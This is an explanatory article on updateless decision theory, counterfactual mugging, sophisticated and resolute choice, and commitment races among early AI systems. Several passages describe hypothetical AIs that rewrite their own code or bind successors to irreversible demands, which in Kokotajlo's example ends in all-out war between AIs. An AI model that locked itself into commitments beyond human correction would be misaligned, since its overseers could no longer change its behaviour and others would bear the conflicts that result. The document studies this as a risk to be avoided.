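# Updateless decision theory and commitment races among early AI systems

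## Commitments, policies and the game of Chicken

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of theories about how an agent should choose when it receives information before acting. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, began it in 2009. In most accounts of rational choice, an agent should learn what it can and then take the act that looks best given what it has learned. In UDT, the agent should instead choose a policy using the probabilities it held before the information arrived, and then follow that policy. The difference matters most when other agents can predict what the agent will do, because they will adjust their behavior to the prediction.

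People who work on AI worry about commitments in bargaining. An agent that has visibly committed itself can often get more out of a negotiation, and if several agents know this, each has a reason to commit before the others do. The result may be a commitment race, in which each agent gains by committing before it learns of the others' commitments, and all of them commit sooner than is good for them. The worry is mainly about early AI systems, meaning AIs that can bind themselves or their successors before they have thought through bargaining and decision theory. Such a system might lock in a demand that it would have dropped after a little more thought. Most of the ideas in this dispute come from older work in game theory, and the game of Chicken is enough to introduce them.

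### The game

In Chicken, two drivers steer straight at each other, and each must either swerve or dare (drive on). Each driver's best outcome is to dare while the other swerves, and the worst outcome for both is a crash. The table gives both drivers' utilities for each outcome, with the row driver's first. Utilities express how much a driver wants each outcome, so a higher number is better even when all of them are zero or below.

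| | Column swerves | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **Row dares** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

The values 0, −1 and −10 come from *Open-minded updatelessness*, an essay by Macé, Clifton and Kollin on how AI systems might make bad commitments. Their diagram leaves the payoff for mutual swerving as a variable. The −0.5 here is arbitrary, and any number between −1 and 0 would keep the outcomes in the same order.

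Suppose Row expects Column to swerve. Daring then gives Row 0 and swerving gives −0.5, so Row dares. If Row expects Column to dare, daring gives −10 and swerving gives −1, so Row swerves. Column reasons in the same way. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, called Nash equilibria, in which neither driver could do better by changing only their own choice. In one, Row dares and Column swerves, and in the other, Column dares and Row swerves. They are called "pure" equilibria because neither driver leaves the choice to chance. Each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which will occur.

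A driver who is unsure what the other will do has to compare acts by their expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If Row thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that Column will dare, daring has an expected utility of −0.2 and swerving −0.51, so Row should dare. At 10 per cent, the figures are −1 and −0.55, so Row should swerve. The two acts have equal expected utility at 1 in 19, a little over 5 per cent. Because a crash is so bad, Column can give Row reason to swerve by convincing Row that there is a 6 per cent chance, rather than a certainty, that Column will dare.

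### Binding oneself

This is why each driver wants to be seen to move first. Once Row knows that Column has irreversibly committed to daring, Row can only choose between −1 and −10. The usual illustration is a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other car. The New Statesman, discussing Chicken in Cold War strategy, mentions this gesture and feigned drunkenness as ways in which it could be rational to appear irrational. Unlike feigning drunkenness, throwing out the wheel leaves the driver unable to swerve.

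The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Fontaine (2024) places among the most influential analysts of commitment, made the general point in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He wrote that in bargaining, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, simply announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, so he would rather walk away. Because the seller can see this, the buyer gets the house for $16,000 by making some of his own options worse.

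A commitment is a step that binds an agent's later choices, and it is credible when others have good reason to believe that the agent will keep it. Slantchev (2014), in the university lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, explains that threats are hard to make credible because carrying one out hurts the person who made it, so an opponent expects him to back out if he can. He can solve this by removing the option to back out in a way that is both observable and irreversible. Schelling describes a buyer who commits to a maximum price by betting a third party that he won't pay more, and notes that the seller might reverse the commitment by paying the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Slantchev illustrates an unobservable commitment with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets build a doomsday device that no one can call off and do not tell the Americans about it.

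Slantchev also calculates the value of a credible commitment in a game with the same structure as Chicken. In his version a player gets 1 for winning, −1 for backing down, −5 for disaster and 0 if neither side escalates. He argues that without commitments each side would escalate one time in five and have an expected payoff of −0.2. If one player first burns a bridge, making its own retreat impossible, the opponent backs down and the committed player gets 1. With the payoffs in the table above, a player would expect about −0.53 without commitments and get 0 by committing first.

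The features that make a commitment credible also make it hard to correct. Slantchev considers a system that retaliates automatically, without a human decision. Its threat is perfectly believable, but a warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere, and nobody can then stop the response.

The tactic also fails if both sides use it. Schelling imagines two bargainers who can bind themselves absolutely by signing a letter, but whose letters take time to arrive. If they could hear each other at once, the first firm offer would win. By post, each may sign before the other's letter arrives, leaving both bound to incompatible demands and no sale. In Chicken, two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment get −10 each. Schelling adds that the advantage may go to the party known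 to be unreachable, since a commitment cannot deter someone who never hears of it. An agent that receives the news but has arranged not to change its decision in response is in much the same position, provided that the other side knows about this arrangement.

Many commitments are conditional on what others do or have committed to. Threats and promises are both of this kind. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), writing on the Cuban missile crisis, describe a threat as a response rule that hurts both sides if it is carried out. Slantchev notes that a threat is a burden to its maker when it fails, whereas a promise is a burden when it succeeds. Conditional commitments are often useful to everyone involved. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) list the ability to make them among four capabilities that AI systems need in order to cooperate. In one of their examples,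 a self-driving car needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and another car will make room only if the first commits to moving on rather than staying in the other car's lane. They also warn that some cooperative capabilities are close to coercive ones.

### Policies, priors and updatelessness

A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might observe, including situations that may never arise. An act, by contrast, is a single choice, such as swerving now.

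Macé and colleagues use a version of Chicken in which the distinction decides the outcome. One driver, Alice, faces a predictor who knows exactly how she will respond to any move. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees that move before making her own. Her policy specifies what she does if the predictor swerves and what she does if it dares, so there are four possible policies. The predictor chooses the best move for itself against Alice's actual policy.

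| If the predictor swerves, Alice will | If the predictor dares, Alice will | The predictor therefore | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| dare | dare | swerves | 0 |
| dare | swerve | dares | −1 |
| swerve | dare | swerves | −0.5 |
| swerve | swerve | dares | −1 |

If Alice considers each observation separately, her best response is to dare if the predictor has swerved and to swerve if it has dared, as in the second row. But a driver known to respond this way gets −1, while a driver known to dare regardless gets 0 and never has to crash. Although the predictor moves first, this gives it no advantage if Alice's policy is already settled when it makes its prediction.

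An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it takes in a given piece of information. Judging a policy ex ante means evaluating it using the prior.

An *updateful* agent chooses each act using the probabilities it holds after taking its observations into account. If Alice is updateful and sees the predictor dare, she swerves, because a payoff of −1 is better than −10.

An *updateless* agent chooses the policy that is best ex ante and follows it whatever it later observes. If Alice is updateless and sure that she faces this predictor, she chooses the policy of always daring, and would dare even if she saw the predictor dare.

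How well the updateless Alice does depends on her prior. Macé and colleagues add a second type of opponent, a "crazy" one who dares whatever Alice's policy is. Let *p* be the probability that Alice's prior gives to meeting this type. If her policy is always to dare, she gets 0 against the normal predictor and −10 against the crazy one, so her expected utility is −10*p*. If her policy is to swerve whenever the other dares, both types dare and she gets −1 for certain. Always daring is therefore better if *p* is below one in ten. If she puts *p* at 2 per cent, always daring has an expected utility of −0.2, so she adopts that policy. If the other car then dares, she knows that she has met the crazy type, because the normal predictor would have swerved. If she is updateless, she still dares, even though she knows that they will crash.

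People disagree about whether that could be the rational thing to do, and Chicken is only one of the cases in dispute. Another is counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which an agent can pay for the sake of a reward it would have received only if a coin had landed the other way. The calculation also assumes that Alice has thought of the crazy driver. The problem is harder with unawareness, which means not having conceived of a possibility.

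### Three questions that are easily confused

Arguments about updatelessness often conflate three questions: whether it is rational, whether people should build AI systems to be updateless, and whether AI systems will become updateless without anyone intending it. *Coherent Care*, an essay by a defender of UDT, draws a similar distinction between a design stance and a naturalist stance. In the design stance, the task is to find the decision procedure that does best across the widest range of problems, as if an engineer with full control over an agent were deciding what to build. The naturalist stance treats decision theory as a description of agency as it is found in the world. Forecasting what AI systems will become is a narrower task than describing agency, but it is also descriptive, and showing what an ideal agent ought to do cannot settle it.

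Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone may doubt that a rational person in Alice's seat would drive on, and still want to build machines that do so, because a machine with that reputation would seldom have to. Someone else may think updatelessness is perfectly rational but want to keep it out of early AI systems, whose priors may be poor. AI systems may also become updateless whatever their designers prefer. Macé and colleagues hold that an agent known to be updateless has an advantage over updateful ones in a commitment race, and they infer that such races might push agents to become updateless as early as possible. This incentive would exist even if updatelessness were philosophically mistaken, but it depends on other agents being able to tell whether an agent is updateless.

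Defenders of UDT hold that an agent should choose its policy in advance and keep to it, though they need not think the theory is complete. *Coherent Care*, for example, expressly declines to argue that UDT is the perfect decision theory. Those who worry about commitment races can accept the whole case for binding oneself and still expect it to end badly, because every agent has the same incentive to commit early, and early AI systems would be choosing their policies when they understand least. Others think the danger is overstated, arguing that an agent capable enough to make such commitments would also be capable enough to foresee the race and stay out of it.

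## The case for choosing a policy before learning the facts

Defenders of UDT argue mainly from cases in which an agent does worse because it decides only after learning the facts. The best-known case comes from Nesov's 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging* on the web forum LessWrong.

### Counterfactual mugging

A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $1,000 only if it would have. The predictor never lies or misjudges what the agent would do, and the agent knows this. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor asks for the money.

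| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected gain before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | +$1,000 | $450 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, an agent would commit to paying. But an updateful agent that has seen heads assigns tails zero probability, so it compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses. Since the predictor can tell that the agent would refuse, the agent also gets nothing when the coin lands tails.

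Nesov used larger stakes and swapped the sides of the coin. His agent pays $100 on tails and the prize on heads is $10,000, so before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. He also ruled out the easy reasons for paying. The predictor will never return, so the agent has no reputation to protect. The agent learns of the game only after the toss, so it cannot bind itself beforehand with a contract that fines it for refusing, as Schelling's house buyer bound himself with a bet. Nesov even supposed that the coin was always going to land tails, so the predictor was never going to hand over the prize. A commenter on the post pointed to a similar case by Korff, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported in 2007.

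Defenders of UDT agree that an agent who has seen heads gains nothing by paying. They think it should pay anyway, because even then it should compare policies rather than acts, and the best policy includes paying.

### The rule

Write *h* for a complete history, meaning one full way that events could turn out, *P* for the prior and *U* for utility. The value of a policy π is

EU(π) = Σ P(*h* | π) × U(*h*)

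where the sum runs over every possible history. An updateless agent finds the policy with the highest value and then does whatever that policy prescribes for the observation it makes. An updateful agent that has observed *o* instead gives each act *a* the value Σ P(*h* | *a*, *o*) × U(*h*). In counterfactual mugging, the disagreement comes entirely from the *o*. Once the agent conditions on heads, every history with tails has probability zero and the $1,000 drops out of the sum.

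An updateless agent can still use information. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. The policy that scores best on average over all the possible orders of draws is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. After one red ball is drawn, the agent therefore says 4/9, as an updateful agent would.

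*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a variant of counterfactual mugging to show when information should change the agent's choice. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the one that counts. If, on tails, the predictor works out what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice tosses, the best policy is to estimate the bias from them and pay if the chance of heads is below 10 in 11. If the predictor instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the best policy is to pay regardless of the practice tosses. An updateless agent therefore responds to evidence unless, judged from its prior, a policy of ignoring it would do better.

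### From Dai's proposal to functional decision theory

Dai published his proposal five months after Nesov's post. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, had talked about a "timeless decision theory" without publishing it, and Dai tried to combine ideas from the forum's discussions with some of his own. He takes the position of an AI's decision algorithm, which has access to its own source code, receives a string containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to choose an output. Dai treats the world as a program that runs this algorithm, perhaps in several places, and the AI considers what would happen in all of them if the algorithm gave one output rather than another. The predictor's model of the AI is one of those places, so the AI's answer on heads also determines what the predictor finds on tails. The AI never sets the probability of a world to zero because of what it has observed,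 but it can ignore worlds in which its output makes no difference.

This version, now known as UDT 1.0, chooses one output at a time. In 2010 Dai found a problem it could not solve. A predictor copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. Copy 1 considers answering A. If this implies that copy 2 also answers A, then answering B would imply that copy 2 answers B, and both get nothing either way. If it implies that copy 2 answers B, then A and B look equally good, and copy 1 might as well say A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also says A, so neither gets anything.

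Dai's solution, UDT 1.1, was to choose the whole policy at once. A policy assigns answer A or B to each copy, so there are four possible policies, two of which give the copies different answers. If the copies break the tie between those two in the same way, both settle on the same policy, such as "1 answers A, 2 answers B", and each follows its own part. Demski and colleagues describe a similar failure with one agent. It presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then presses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and otherwise nothing. Under UDT 1.0, the agent presses red if its prior says that its other self will probably press red, whereas under UDT 1.1 it chooses both presses together and picks green each time.

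McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out UDT 1.1 as a procedure. Before looking at its input, the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and stores the best one. It then looks up its answer in that mapping. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, presented policy selection as one of two promising ideas for a decision theory that artificial systems could approximate. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI.

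Yudkowsky and Soares later developed functional decision theory (FDT), which Dai calls MIRI's variant of UDT in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares FDT with the two main updateful theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Given what it has observed, a CDT agent chooses the act with the best effects, while an EDT agent chooses the act that would be the best news. Unlike a CDT agent, an FDT agent chooses a decision rule without conditioning on its observations, and it counts whatever follows logically from that rule, including the behavior of any copies of itself, as an effect of its choice.

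The difference shows up in a problem with two transparent boxes, one of which holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box on seeing it full, and is otherwise empty. A CDT or EDT agent would take both boxes if it saw the million, so it will rarely see it. An FDT agent would take only the full box. MacDermott and colleagues attribute this to updatelessness, because an updateless version of CDT would give the same answer. FDT's broader notion of an effect matters in other cases, such as playing against a copy of oneself.

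### The self-modification argument

Suppose an updateful agent hears about counterfactual mugging before the toss and can alter its own code. If it leaves its code unchanged, it will refuse on heads and get nothing on tails. If it rewrites itself to pay, it expects to gain $450, so by its own standards it should do so even if the rewrite costs up to $450. The same reasoning applies to every such case it can foresee, so an updateful agent that plans ahead would turn itself into something close to an updateless one. The usual conclusion, which appears in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, is that if an agent built on another theory would switch to acting like UDT, its designers should have used UDT in the first place.

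Chicken shows what an agent can gain in a conflict by being updateless. Against the predictor described earlier, the rule selects the policy of always daring, which gets Alice 0, while an updateful Alice gets −1. The updateful Alice would give up almost a full unit of utility to have a different disposition before the predictor examines her. In this version of Chicken, Alice never has to carry out the part of her policy that would hurt her unless her opponent dares regardless, whereas in counterfactual mugging an agent with the better policy loses $100 whenever the coin lands heads. Demski and colleagues apply the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence, where agents that follow CDT or EDT cannot credibly promise to retaliate if retaliating would leave them worse off when the time came.

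The argument has a gap, because an agent that follows CDT will rewrite itself only if doing so can affect the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, the original version of the box problem, the second box is opaque, and the predictor fills it if it expects the agent to take only that box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that the predictor might base its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. An adult who follows CDT then has no causal reason to become someone who takes one box. Self-modification would make such an agent updateless about future predictions but not about past ones. It does not cover Nesov's case, in which the coin lands before the agent has heard of the game.

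It is also unclear how much we learn about rationality from the fact that an agent would profit by rewriting itself. If a powerful being rewarded people for becoming foolish, it could be rational to become foolish, but foolish acts would still be foolish. The critique *On Functional Decision Theory* traces the dispute to the way FDT's proponents judge rationality by how well agents with a given pattern of behavior fare. In the transparent-box problem, agents who take one box mostly leave with $1 million, while those who take both mostly leave with $1,000. But an agent already looking at the boxes always gets $1,000 more by taking both, so on the critic's view the predictor is rewarding irrational people.

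Updateless agents do not always fare better, either. Dai gives an example in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Random pairs play the game once in a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents that nobody can identify. The UDT agents cooperate because most of their partners reason as they do, and the CDT agents do better by defecting against them.

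### Why pay once the coin has landed?

Defenders have the most trouble justifying paying the $100 after seeing heads. Even if the agent would have committed to paying had it known about the game, it made no such commitment. Defenders often say that rational agents should win, but an agent that has seen heads seems to win by keeping its money.

Some commenters on Nesov's post answered by imagining that the coin had landed the other way. Suppose the predictor tells you that it would have given you the prize, but worked out that you would have refused to pay. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when asked. But someone who has seen heads can just as easily be glad to be the sort of person who refuses.

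Another reply appeals to the purpose of a decision theory. People choose how to make decisions before they know which coins will land heads, and from that position paying has the higher expected value. Defenders see no reason to switch to a different standard when the predictor asks for the money. Even critics tend to accept this argument for muggings that have yet to happen, but it is less persuasive for an agent that first encounters the idea when the predictor asks for $100. Defenders also concede that an agent whose prior already included the result of the toss should refuse. Whether an agent should pay therefore depends largely on which prior counts as its own, and the rule does not settle this.

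A symmetrical version of the game makes paying look better. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, then gives the agent $1,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $900, while one that never pays gets nothing. But an updateful agent might also pay, if it treats its choice as evidence of what it would have done after the other result, so this case supports updatelessness less than it seems to.

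The choice may also depend on what the agent values. Demski and colleagues compare UDT to maximizing total welfare across an agent's possible selves, where the self who sees heads gives up a little so that the self who sees tails can gain a lot. An agent that cares only about the self it turns out to be lacks this reason to pay. Dai raises this as a problem for his own theory in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He thinks UDT assumes away such values, which philosophers call indexical, although humans seem to have them.

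Finally, some predictors might reward refusal. A commenter on Nesov's post proposed "No-mega", a predictor who gives money only to people who would have refused to pay. Suppose the agent has probability *p* of meeting No-mega, who offers $1,000, and otherwise faces the ordinary game. A policy of paying is worth 450(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth 1,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. An updateless agent can do this calculation, so No-mega does not refute UDT, but it does show that an agent using UDT cannot decide whether to pay the mugger without a prior over the predictors it might meet.

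### Sophisticated and resolute choice

Philosophers were debating a version of this problem before UDT existed. They distinguish three ways of handling a plan that will look bad later. A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best now and abandons it when it stops looking best. A sophisticated chooser works out what it will want to do later and considers only plans it will carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it because of that earlier decision. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier defended versions of resolute choice.

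In counterfactual mugging, the naive chooser plans to pay and then refuses. The sophisticated chooser foresees that it would refuse, so it never plans to pay. The resolute chooser pays, and is the only one of the three with an expected gain of $450. The updateless agent acts the same way as the resolute chooser.

Defenders of UDT sometimes argue that updateful theories are inconsistent over time, because agents that follow them want to commit to paying and then don't pay. Sylvester Kollin, who co-wrote *Open-minded updatelessness*, objected in an online discussion that this is true only of naive choice. A sophisticated chooser refuses the mugger and never departs from its plan. Dai replied by asking whether an agent that could adopt any decision theory would keep the one it has. Sophisticated choice seems to fail this test, because before the coin toss the agent would turn itself into one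 that pays. Kollin noted that philosophers have studied a similar property, called self-recommendation. He was unsure how sophisticated and resolute choice would do on it, but agreed that sophisticated choice might undermine itself.

When another participant defined a stable theory as one that always agrees with its own resolute version, Kollin said this sounded question-begging, and it does, because a sophisticated chooser fails by definition. Dai's test is fairer because it relies only on the agent's own preferences. But a sophisticated chooser can accept that it would like to be able to bind itself and still deny that it is irrational. On this view, agents that cannot bind themselves do worse in certain situations because of bad luck, not because they made a mistake.

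### Would an updateless agent leave itself alone?

Dai's test helps UDT's defenders only if UDT passes it. Informally, it seems to, because an agent that already does whatever it would have wanted to commit to doesn't need commitments. But Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof when they took up the question in 2025. They say a property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it, and they sketch several theorems.

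A UDT 1.1 agent provably never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world is "fair", meaning that an agent's utility depends only on how it effectively behaves. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behavior without it, and in a fair world the two have the same expected utility. The agent may therefore be indifferent to modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this proof unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot predict. No real agent could plan so completely.

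UDT 1.0 is more realistic because it leaves each choice until it arises, but the theorems about it need stronger assumptions. One version assumes that the agent never falls into coordination failures like the one with the red and green buttons, which amounts to assuming that its own decisions are good. Another version limits each self-modification to changing the response to a single observation, and also requires the agent to know the value of its best choice before knowing what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They present these results as preliminary, and the results do not yet cover agents with logical uncertainty.

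The fairness assumption is especially doubtful in bargaining. Other agents may be able to see that an agent has rewritten its code, but not what policy it followed before. They would then respond to the rewriting itself, so even an updateless agent could gain by publicly restricting its own options.

### Reaching the same policy by updating

An updateful agent might also act on the ex ante optimal policy if it had unusual beliefs about where it is. The predictor in Newcomb's problem might simulate the agent to predict its choice, so the agent might wonder whether it is the simulation. Cooper and colleagues calculate that if the agent gives this a probability of one half, taking one box is better by $499,500 in expectation, even under CDT. This is because taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the opaque box if the agent is simulated, and costs the agent only $1,000 if it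 is real.

The same idea can be applied to counterfactual mugging. An agent asked for $100 could be the real one after heads or a simulation the predictor runs after tails. At even odds, paying is again worth $450. But this argument requires the agent to care about money that goes to its real counterpart, and to doubt the predictor's statement that the coin landed heads, even though Nesov stipulated that the statement is true.

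Earlier work by Piccione and Rubinstein covered problems in which the agent affects the world only through exact copies of itself. In these problems, the ex ante optimal policy is always among those that a CDT agent could endorse, provided that it divides its belief in a particular way among the copies it might be. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to predictors and similar agents that are not copies, proving that it holds whenever the other party's behavior is a differentiable function of the agent's policy. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to decide twice without remembering the first time. Theodora's chance of cooperating depends on Dorothea's own chance, just as it would if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea for each decision and copied the majority five times out of six. That would make six simulations and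 one real Dorothea, so Dorothea should give only a 1 in 7 chance to being the real one.

These theorems weaken the argument from cases, because they show that an agent can often get the benefits of a good policy while still updating. They do not guarantee that it will, since a CDT agent with these beliefs may also accept worse policies. Cooper and colleagues also show that in some problems where a small change in the agent's policy makes the other party's behavior jump, no reasonable set of beliefs about where one is leads CDT to the ex ante optimal policy. Chicken has such a jump if Alice can randomize. With the payoffs used earlier, a predictor that knows only her probability of daring will dare when that probability is below 1 in 19 and swerve when it is above. The positive theorems do not cover this version of Chicken, although a CDT agent might still find the best policy in it.

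## The case that competition pushes AI systems to commit too early

Every party in a negotiation has reasons to choose a policy in advance. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that if all the parties act on those reasons, they may commit too soon and end up in a disaster that none of them wanted. He described his claims as strong but weakly held, and he was not certain that the problem is big.

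### Kokotajlo's argument

The argument is about agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their acts. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than moral philosophers use. Such an agent ignores how its options came about. If a rival has deliberately made one of them worse, it takes the new situation as given and picks the best option that remains.

Kokotajlo says this makes consequentialists both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves, because once a threat has been made, giving in has better consequences than resisting. The updateful Alice, who swerves once she sees that the predictor has dared, is a coward in this sense.

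Concern for reputation usually keeps both tendencies in check. Even a consequentialist child won't hand over lunch money if that would invite much more bullying later. But Kokotajlo thinks reputation protects too little when a single encounter has very high stakes. He also cites the folk theorem, a game theory result that implies very unequal arrangements can be stable even among players who meet repeatedly.

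Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. An agent is "first" in this sense if the others know what it will do by the time they choose, even if it acts after them. Each agent learns about the others while making its own choices, and it yields to the commitments it knows of when it chooses. If Column commits on Monday and Row commits on Tuesday without knowing this, Row has not yielded to anything. If Column could predict on Monday what Row would do on Tuesday, Row was effectively first. This is why the predictor in the earlier example gained nothing by moving before Alice, whose policy was already settled.

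An agent can learn of another agent's commitment by observing it, but it can also work out what the other agent is likely to do by thinking about it. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, points out that even reasoning about the basic incentives of a game can give an agent information that it would rather not have let influence its choice. An agent that wants to be first in Kokotajlo's sense therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought very much.

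Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, since it settles how the agent will respond to everything it might later observe. Real agents cannot work out all the consequences of what they know, so they have to decide how long to think about game theory before settling on a policy. Kokotajlo expects the pressure to commit early to be greatest in acausal bargaining, in which agents that may never communicate try to influence each other through predictions of each other's reasoning. An agent whose thoughts others can predict cannot bluff, and it has a constant incentive to commit before thinking further.

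If two agents make incompatible commitments without knowing about each other, the result is disastrous. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily, but their ideas of a fair demand differ slightly. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

Kokotajlo argues that even a capable AI that foresaw this problem would commit sooner than it otherwise should, because it would weigh the benefits of further thought against the benefits of committing early. When it committed, it might be less wise than people are now, at least in some relevant respects. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which makes the total prize grow, or stopping and taking the larger share. Both do better if they keep passing for a long time, but each would like to stop one turn before the other does.

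Another objection is that an AI gullible enough to rush into commitments would fall for every other argument to "do this now, before it is too late", and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not count on it. He says that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

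### A race with numbers

Kokotajlo gives no probabilities, but simple arithmetic on the Chicken table shows how a race could go wrong. The model below is an illustration, and its figures do not come from the literature.

Each driver chooses whether to commit to daring or to wait, without seeing the other's choice. A driver who waits then sees whether the other has committed, and swerves if so. If both wait, they toss a fair coin to decide who swerves, which is worth −0.5 to each on average.

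| | Column waits | Column commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Row waits** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **Row commits** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

These payoffs are the same as in Chicken. The power to commit moves the game to an earlier stage, when the drivers know less about each other.

Let *p* be the probability Row assigns to Column committing. As with daring in the original game, committing is better if *p* is below 1/19, or about 5.3 per cent. Suppose first that both drivers have accurate beliefs. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, each commits with probability 1/19, and neither can gain by doing anything else. Both commit in only 1 encounter in 361, or about 0.3 per cent. Each driver's expected payoff is about −0.53, compared with −0.5 if both could be trusted to wait, so the race lowers it only slightly.

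Now suppose each driver thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the other will commit. Since this is below 1/19, both commit, and they crash. Each driver calculated correctly but badly underestimated how likely the other was to reason the same way.

The damage is also large when only some agents are mistaken. If half of a population believes that 2 per cent of agents commit and the other half believes that 10 per cent do, the first half commits and the second half waits. Two agents who meet at random then crash a quarter of the time, and the average payoff is about −2.9, which is more than five times as bad as in the equilibrium.

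In this model, mistaken priors cause most of the crashes. The incentive to commit would cause few crashes among agents that judged each other correctly. Agents can often correct a mistaken belief by looking for more evidence, but an agent in a race fears that what it learns will weaken its position. Its prior may also leave out important possibilities.

A worse crash makes agents more cautious. If each driver lost 100 rather than 10 in a crash, committing would be better only when *p* was below 1/199, so drivers who put *p* at 2 per cent would wait. But a driver who was confident enough that the other would yield would still commit, and would lose ten times as much if wrong.

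### Locking in demands before seeing the other side's

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that works to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, describes a simple way this could happen in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs are in dispute over a resource, and each can bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of it. Neither can verify the other's commitment until some time after it is made, so both may lock in 60 per cent before either sees that the other has done the same. Schelling's two bargainers, whose letters crossed in the post, had the same problem.

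An AI could try to avoid this outcome by making its demand revocable, but the other AI could exploit that. Suppose the first AI commits to demanding 60 per cent unless it verifies that the second has made an incompatible commitment, in which case it accepts whatever is left. The second AI could then lock in a demand for 80 per cent and leave the first with 20. The Center points out that an AI that foresees this may prefer to keep its demand unconditional. If both do so, neither has the escape clause that would have let them avoid the outcome. The Center does not conclude that every conditional commitment fails, and much of its agenda concerns ones that might reduce the damage from conflict without inviting higher demands.

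DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which the Center published in June 2026, gives a more general account. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each choose a program that determines what they demand and what they do if bargaining fails. Each program can use information about the other. In one example, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept this. Otherwise, she accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree.

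The model divides the interaction at a time *T*, when both agents first know which single program the other has committed to. After *T*, they report their demands and the fallback actions they would take if they failed to agree, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. They divide the resource if their demands are compatible, but if they have locked in incompatible demands, each carries out its fallback. According to a July revision of the model, *T* depends on when the agents choose and verify their programs, so it need not be an external deadline.

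Before *T*, an agent can commit to restrictions on its program, open or close a channel through which it learns about the other agent's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new capabilities.

Restrictions can be partial, so the choice is less stark than in the race table. Alice might commit never to accept less than half, but leave the rest of her program open until she has learned more. She might hand her remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. Or she might be an AI whose developers have put norms of impartial bargaining into an auditable model specification, a document describing how the AI should behave. Each of these steps secures some of the benefit of committing early, but also closes off some options when Alice may not yet know which ones she will need.

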